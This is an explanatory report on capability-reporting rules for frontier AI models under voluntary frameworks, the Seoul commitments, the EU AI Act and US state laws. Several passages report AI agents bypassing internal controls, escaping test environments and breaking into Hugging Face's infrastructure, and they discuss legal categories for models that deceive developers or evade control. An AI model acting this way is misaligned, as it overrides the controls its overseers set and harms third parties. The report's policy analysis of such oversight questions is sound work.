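# Defining Which AI Capabilities Must Be Reported Before Deployment

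## What is a reportable capability?

A reportable capability is something an AI model can do that its developer must report, or has promised to report, usually to a government, once the developer discovers or foresees it. The idea applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Officials want reports on high-impact capabilities, those that could lead to large-scale harm, and developers broadly share their concern. Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets levels of capability (capability thresholds) and specifies what happens when a model reaches them. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve such frameworks. The dangers that came up most often were help with biological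 weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

A list of dangers does not define which capabilities developers should report, how strong those capabilities must be, or when to report them. The word "cyberattacks", for example, gives little guidance to a developer whose new model can find a vulnerability in a web server. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reviewed the American, European and voluntary rules of the time and concluded that they underspecified what information developers should report.

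### Capability, risk, behaviour and incident

A capability is something a model can do with given tools and a given amount of effort, whether or not anyone ever asks it to. For example, a model might be able to find an unknown flaw in widely used server software and write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

Risk depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A model's ability to find software flaws is welcome and poses little risk if only the company's own security engineers can use the model, and they use it to find and patch flaws. The risk is far greater if anyone on the internet can use it without safeguards, even though the capability is the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses vulnerability detection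 as its standard example of a capability that can both help and harm.

The difference determines who has to report. Google DeepMind, in the framework that METR quotes, aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical capability level and also poses "an unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Under this test of risk, a company confident in its safeguards could have the exploit-writing model and not need to report it.

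A behaviour, or tendency, is what a model usually does. A model that can write exploits may never break into anything unless a user asks, or it may turn to an exploit whenever it gets stuck on an unrelated task. Testers measure capability by pushing the model as hard as they can, and tendency by giving it ordinary work and watching what it does. A model can also have harmful tendencies but too little capability to do much damage.

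An incident is an event that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Existing disclosure duties are firmest for incidents. According to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, American public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, while no broad federal requirement makes AI developers disclose an alarming new capability that has not yet caused concrete harm. A rule about capabilities would start the reporting period on the day a test first showed that the agents could break in, rather than on or after the day of the break-in, as a rule about incidents does.

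### How a capability comes to light

The Frontier Model Forum sorts tests of what a model can do by method and by purpose. The methods are benchmarks (fixed problems with comparable scores), red-teaming (people play the attacker and look for weak points) and controlled trials (one group of people works with the model and another without it). A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Testers usually run it before the developer adds safeguards, and they may use special prompts, extra tools or further training to bring the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. A safeguard evaluation comes afterwards and checks whether the protections hold. An uplift study measures how much better people do with the model than with, for example, web search alone. For the exploit writer, the maximal evaluation shows whether the model can produce the exploit,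 the safeguard evaluation whether the public version refuses to, and the uplift study whether a mediocre hacker gets further with its help. Neither a refusal nor a low score on a test with little elicitation proves that the capability is absent. Written safety frameworks are weak on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them and gave seven 10% or less for how they deal with later training and tools that can raise a model's abilities.

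A model passes through several stages before its public release, and a capability can appear at any of them. The first is a planned training run, for which the developer has chosen the data and the amount of computing and may already have forecast the result. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that testers can examine. METR records that Meta evaluates a first checkpoint, and that Microsoft runs its screening tests during the main phase of training, after it, and again before deployment. The company's own staff and software agents often then start using the model, which is called internal deployment. Next, selected partners get access, perhaps a government laboratory or a few customers, and then the public does. "Before deployment" is therefore ambiguous. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that run only inside the company, whereas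 Google DeepMind promises a risk assessment for a model's first external deployment, so two developers could both report "before deployment" at different stages. A model can also be dangerous before the developer gives anyone outside access, because a thief who copies it from a poorly secured company gets the capability too.

The case for reporting before release is mostly that it gives people time to prepare. If the makers of the server software hear about the exploit writer two months ahead, they can patch before release; if they hear on release day, attackers can start just as early as they can. Pistillo and Stix add that researchers gain time to build safeguards, and that a government that knows little about capabilities may regulate too much as easily as too little. Reporting also has drawbacks. Tests and paperwork take skilled people away from other work. A report on a dangerous capability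 is dangerous if it leaks, and a rival who learns of the capability may speed up its own work. Some reports will be false alarms, because a model can pass a test without giving any actual attacker much help, and officials who receive many of these will stop reading reports closely. How serious these drawbacks are depends heavily on how the rule is drafted. A narrow trigger brings fewer needless reports but raises the chance of missing a dangerous capability, and secure handling reduces the risk of leaks without removing it.

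### The five parts of a reporting rule

Anyone who drafts a reporting rule, as a law or as a promise, has to settle five things:

- The trigger is the condition that makes a report due, for example a test in which the model writes a working exploit without human help. Some drafters use a proxy instead, something easier to measure than the capability, such as the amount of computation that went into training.
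- The content is what the developer hands over. It could be a one-line notice, the test scores, the method behind them, or the exploit itself.
- The deadline is the time the developer has once the trigger is met.
- The recipient is whoever gets the report, such as a regulator, a government testing institute, other developers or the public.
- The handling covers who may read the report, how the recipient stores it, and whether the recipient may pass it on to other agencies or to allied governments.

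Drafters often fix one part precisely and leave another nearly blank.

| Rule or promise | Exact | Open | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | Deadline: four business days. Content: nature, scope, timing and likely impact | Trigger: the company judges whether the incident is material to investors | CNA |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Trigger: the model needs stronger protection than ASL-2, Anthropic's baseline safety standard | Deadline: unstated. Recipient: "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | METR |
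| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Content: a list of the types of information to share | Recipient: "appropriate government authorities" | Stelling and colleagues |

An exact reporting deadline is ineffective if the trigger for reporting is vague. Under the securities rule, a company must disclose an incident within four days only if the company itself finds the incident material. The trigger is the most important part of a reporting rule because, if it is unclear, a developer can meet every other requirement and still never send a report.

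Some promises leave almost everything unspecified. In 2023 leading AI companies told the White House that they would "work toward information sharing" among companies and governments on subjects that included "dangerous or emergent capabilities". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which quotes this wording, checks sharing with companies and sharing with governments separately, although the companies promised both in a single sentence. They set no deadline and did not say which capabilities they meant.

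### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The most widely signed promise on the subject is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records its last additions in February 2025.

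*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, contains eight commitments. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their models, including before deployment (Commitment I). They also agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing them (Commitment II). In the extreme, they agree not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds (Commitment IV).

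Under Commitment VII, signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Where something has to stay out of the public record, they should still give "more detailed information" to trusted actors, such as their home governments or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

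That sentence comes closer to settling the recipient than any of the other four parts. The text defines a home government as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. It gives no trigger or deadline. The content is whatever "more detailed" information exists about the first six commitments, so test results on the exploit writer could qualify, although the word "capability" does not appear in Commitment VII. On handling, the text establishes only that the information is unsuitable for publication. The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the requirement further, and it is unclear whether it qualifies the choice of recipient or the sharing itself.

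Thresholds can also vary, because the text allows signatories to define them by capabilities, by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could both keep their commitments even if one counted the exploit writer as above its threshold because of what it can do, and the other counted an identical model as below its threshold because its safeguards work. Pistillo and Stix still saw Commitment VII as an opening, and proposed reading "more detailed information" to include the simpler skills that lead up to a high-impact capability.

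### What the signatories have done since

All the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Adding those two makes eight, which matches the figure in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

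A company can publish a framework without firmly promising to inform a government. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on how definitely they commit to sharing information with governments and other developers. G42 and Anthropic got 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%, while seven of the twelve got 25% or less. OpenAI got 10% because it mentions working with governments and industry bodies without specifying what it would share. Even a high-scoring commitment can omit some capabilities. Anthropic undertook to share worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, but this would not cover the exploit writer. Companies also change their commitments. Anthropic has since replaced the policy quoted in the table above with a version 3, and xAI changed a commitment to notify law enforcement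 "immediately" to a statement that it "may" do so.

These scores rate written promises, and practice is harder to observe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. Compliance with Commitment VII is inherently hard to check because the public learns of a private report only if one of the parties mentions it.

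The visible part is early access for government testers. Politico reported in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, the British institute worked with Anthropic on an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such access partly provides what Commitment VII describes, but it differs from a report because the government learns what its own testers find, while the developer need not disclose what its staff already know.

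Government decisions may change who counts as a "trusted actor" from one month to the next, whatever the developer would prefer. In September 2026 the White House wanted an American review before the British institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By mid-October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). In the United States, the natural recipient of reports is the former US AI Safety Institute, later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, an annual budget of $10 million and staff who reported informally to a White House office, as the Associated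 Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

In October the administration's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models. Under that wording, developers would not have to report a model that can write exploits but has done so only in a test.

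## How does European Union law define "high-impact capabilities"?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", even if nothing has gone wrong. Providers are the companies that put a model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The definition of "high-impact capabilities" depends only on how a model compares with the best models of the day and, in practice, on how much computing went into its training. Despite what the phrase suggests, it does not depend on whether the model has abilities that could do great harm, such as writing a working exploit for widely used server software.

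### From the definition to the duty

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". "Models" here means general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

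Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models.

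Under Article 51(1), a model becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in one of two ways. Point (a) covers models that have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

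For decisions under point (b), the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it has access to. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* adds the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and training compute. Several of these criteria measure size or popularity, so a model with very many users could qualify even if it is less capable than the best models.

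Article 51(2) sets the only numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The figure was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Notice can be due before training begins. The drafters reasoned that a provider can tell beforehand whether a model will pass the threshold, because companies allocate computing power well in advance (recital 112 in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*).

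For many language models, the Commission accepts 6 × P × D as an approximation of training compute, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A planned model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its provider should notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore actually be above the threshold, and its provider has to keep monitoring compute during and after training.

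A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission, but it must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and wants actual or forecast benchmark results in support. It does not accept safeguards as a reason, so a company with the exploit-writing model could not avoid classification by showing that the public version refuses to write exploits, although that might be enough to avoid a report under Google DeepMind's framework. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

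The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk itself, either under Annex XIII or because the provider failed to notify it. Failure to notify can also lead to a fine. The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

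This reporting rule is more precise than most of the voluntary promises. It has a numerical trigger, a two-week deadline and a named recipient, and providers file through a secure platform called EU SEND. But the notice needs little content. The guidelines call in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method behind the estimate. They call for benchmark results only from a provider that wants to show that its model is not among the most advanced. A company that accepts the classification can therefore file a valid notice about the exploit-writing model without mentioning exploits.

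### Why a relative definition?

The EU has good reasons to define high-impact capabilities by comparison. The drafters believed that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", and they accepted in recital 111 that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release. If so, the most advanced models deserve attention because nobody has much experience with them. A comparison with the frontier covers a new model whatever it can do, including anything that a list of named dangers would miss because nobody had thought of it.

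A comparison also stays useful longer than a fixed level. Performance that was exceptional in 2023 may be ordinary three years later, so a fixed level would cover more and more models that regulators already understand. The European Commission does not read the definition as referring to any fixed level of capability, and it expects the level to rise "as capabilities increase and risks evolve".

The harm a model can do does not depend on how it ranks against other models, though. A model that can break into a hospital's servers is no less able to do so after a rival releases a better one. Someone may have patched the servers by then, but Article 3(64) does not take this into account. The definition can also err in the opposite direction, since the leading models of a given year would have high-impact capabilities even if they posed little danger.

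The comparison itself is also unclear in several ways:

- The Act does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced". It could be the top one, the top five or everything released in the past year.
- A model might equal the leaders at writing exploits and trail them at everything else. Recital 111 calls for measures that predict "generality", which suggests an overall comparison, but the wording of Article 3(64) does not rule out a comparison skill by skill.
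- Capabilities must be "recorded", and the definition does not specify who records them. A provider can look up its rivals' public benchmark scores but not their private tests.
- The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer's best internal model may therefore not count as part of the frontier at all.

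The definition of systemic risk does not resolve these doubts because it relies on the same phrase. A model with high-impact capabilities is automatically classified as having systemic risk, and systemic risk is defined as a risk specific to those capabilities. Article 3(65) mentions harm, but in broad terms such as "public health" and "society as a whole", and a model can qualify without its provider finding any such harm. Harm affects classification mainly when a provider tries to prove its absence. The law firm DLA Piper considers this difficult because the provider would have to show that various abilities have not emerged and will not emerge. The firm also notes that the Commission has broad leeway in deciding which models are the most advanced.

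### Three models that test the definition

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if it trails the frontier. Its provider must notify the Commission even if it expects to rebut the presumption. Rebuttal requires evidence "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and the Commission will consider both benchmark scores and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance than one at 10^26 with the same scores. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. If most of them trail the leaders, the Commission will receive many notices about models that the definition was not meant to catch.

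Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it further until it matches the most capable models. The later training counts towards the total, so the provider must notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 FLOP. If the total stops at 9 × 10^24, the answer depends on whether one follows the Act or the Commission's guidelines. Article 52(1) of the Act requires notice of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, so on this reading the provider must still notify.

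The European Commission disagrees. According to footnotes in its guidelines, only two things can trigger notice until a delegated act adds to them: passing the compute threshold, or making a large modification to a model that already has the EU's high-impact capabilities. (A delegated act is secondary legislation with which the Commission can amend or supplement details of the Act.) This reading is easier to apply but fits the wording of Article 52 less well. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question. The Commission also accepts that a model has systemic risk from the moment it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Oddly, then, a provider whose model meets that condition without either trigger would have to carry out risk assessments but would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, but only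 after someone had identified it.

Models of this kind may not be rare. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, and the guidelines let it leave the larger model's training compute out of its total. It must still count the compute used to generate training data that is not public. Another company might also train the model further. The Commission would normally treat that company as a provider in its own right only if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. DLA Piper has seen fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, quickly change what a model can do with far less compute than that.

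If a model led in 2024 but no longer does, its provider probably does not have to notify the Commission yet, but will have to later. The model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and that figure does not change when rivals overtake it. However, providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. When the provider notifies, it can argue that the model has fallen behind, because the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification".

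A provider that notified while its model was still among the most advanced is in a weaker position. Read literally, Article 3(64) would no longer cover the model once it fell behind the most advanced models, but Article 52 contains no procedure for ending its classification. Providers present their arguments against classification with the notification, and reassessment is available only for models that the European Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The grace period could also delay reporting, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle, including any later training by its provider, and applies the 2027 deadline to the whole lifecycle. On this reading, a provider that keeps improving a model from 2024 until it leads again could wait until August 2027 to report it.

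### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers whose models already count as having systemic risk, so it does not change who must notify. However, it covers the specific capabilities and harms that Article 3(64) leaves out.

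Under the chapter, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission wants providers of the most advanced models to address dangers including cyber offence, manipulation of people, humans losing control of a model, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. For cyber offence, a signatory might set a tier at the point where a model writes a working exploit for hardened server software without human help, which is the kind of capability-based criterion that the Act's own definition lacks.

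However, the signatories write these tiers themselves, so two companies could place the exploit writer in different tiers, as they could under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Passing a tier also does not trigger a notice under Article 52.

The Code has deadlines of its own:

| Document or event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework, which contains the tiers | Ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market |
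| Copy of the framework for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models | Within five business days of the framework's completion |
| Model report, which covers the model's risks and safeguards | By the time the model reaches the market, with a short extension in some cases |
| Serious incident | Within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |

The framework must also set out who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the Code's commitment on systemic risk responsibility (Commitment 8) that most needs clarification.

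Under these deadlines, the Commission could learn about a large model before its training starts, but it might not receive a full account of what the model can do until release day. If the exploit writer's ability appeared halfway through training, neither the notice nor the model report would necessarily reveal it before release. The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate informally during training, which could fill this gap, but this cooperation is voluntary.

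### Revision and enforcement

Under the Act, the Commission must update the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

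A higher compute threshold would exempt some models that trail the frontier, but it would still miss efficient models that match the frontier with less compute, and it might miss more of them. Catching those models requires a measure of capability. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on how to categorise models, and the AI Office has asked outside experts for input on evaluations of systemic-risk models (European Commission, *Call for participants*). Until a delegated act makes such work a legal criterion, the Commission's interpretation of the duty to notify still depends on compute.

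The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, a spokesman told reporters in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

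The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the Office. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so the Office must already have had some idea of which providers those were. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests covered safety, external testing and monitoring models after release, while another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

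On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on cases in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission replied that it had so far sent only requests for information.

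These cases also raise the question of how far the Act applies to a model before release. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, argues in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the relevant duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market, which leaves the status of unreleased models unclear. The Commission's guidelines support a wider reading for models headed for release, since they date a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and require providers to assess systemic risk throughout. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. A company that built the exploit writer only for its own research, with no plan to release it or build a service on it, would probably not have to notify anyone under Article 52, however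 much compute it had used.

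## What do United States rules require developers to report?

No US federal law in force requires developers to report a dangerous capability just because a test revealed it. California and New York have laws on catastrophic risk from AI, but they require a prompt report only after an incident. The federal government runs a voluntary programme for models with advanced cyber capabilities but keeps its threshold secret. One bill in Congress would require developers to report certain capabilities even without an incident.

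General law fills little of the gap. CNA explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems, for example by concealing known dangers. But that power covers deception and sets no trigger or deadline for reporting test results to the government.

### Executive Order 14110: compute and test results

The first federal attempt to require such reporting was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined largely by capability. These were large, general models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of these tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

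That definition is hard to apply before anyone has tested a model, so the order used training compute as a proxy until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's results in red-team tests. The order specifically mentioned tests of whether a model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. Companies therefore had to report on capabilities, although compute determined which companies had to report. A developer whose model wrote a working exploit in such a test would have had to disclose the result, even if nobody had misused the model. The EU's notice also depends on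 compute, but it can omit such a result.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finalised the rule.

### California: catastrophic risk and incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

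The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies developers by training compute and revenue, not by what their models can do. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would require a notice to the European Commission but would not be a frontier model in California. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, and a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

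Capabilities matter instead through the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
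- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers helping a person build a biological weapon, but arguably not helping a person carry out a cyberattack, because the cyber clause covers only what the model does without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker gets an exploit from the model and then directs the attack himself, the damage might fall outside the definition, however large it is, though it would be covered if an agent ran the same attack alone. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a model that only repeats published exploits would not qualify.

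### When SB 53 requires a report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The statute's list of contents does not include capabilities or limitations, although the National Law Review describes the report as a summary of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety results.

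The law counts access for selected customers as deployment, but not access mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can redact the public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not have to send the redacted parts to the state.

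A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must send these confidential summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

The only duty with a short deadline concerns a "critical safety incident". All frontier developers must report one to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

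- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable under California's SB 53 without causing actual harm, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrow the list of reportable incidents is. A break-in that injures nobody does not count as a loss of control under SB 53, so California law would have required OpenAI to report this one only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes,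 or if the damage had been catastrophic.

### A capability found in testing

Suppose a large developer finds in March that an unreleased model can break into hardened servers without human help. Nothing has gone wrong, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. If the company's staff use the model and the company judges that this ability creates a catastrophic risk, the finding should appear in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which could arrive up to three months later. If the company releases the model in September, the finding should appear in the transparency report, perhaps on release day. If the company neither uses nor releases the model, no report is due.

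At each point, the state receives a summary of the company's own risk assessment. SB 53 does not specify a capability level at which the assessment must find a catastrophic risk, and it does not require the developer to attach its test scores. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a large developer would risk violating the law if it described the exploit writer as harmless when its own tests suggested otherwise.

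An earlier version of the bill defined dangerous capabilities separately. According to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a committee analysis, amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk" and restricted some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The final law still justifies incident reporting by the government's need to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Its criteria for reportable incidents do not serve that purpose well, because a capability can emerge months before anyone gets hurt.

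However, SB 53 can make a company's own promise binding. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If it fails to follow the framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to tell a government about a model's ability to write exploits would therefore have to do so. It could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

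Employees may also provide information. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A tester who thought the company was hiding such a danger could report it, but the law does not require testers to do so.

By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The statute does not require the department to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves out capabilities.

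### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a broader trigger for reporting. The text on the New York State Senate's website covered specified incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not harm had followed. Reporting still depended on an incident occurring, but the rule came closer to early warning than the law that replaced it.

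Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York's rules close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue.

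The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53. It also treats a capability found in testing as SB 53 does. The capability may appear in a public report at release or in a confidential summary of risk from internal use, but discovering it does not start the deadline for reporting incidents.

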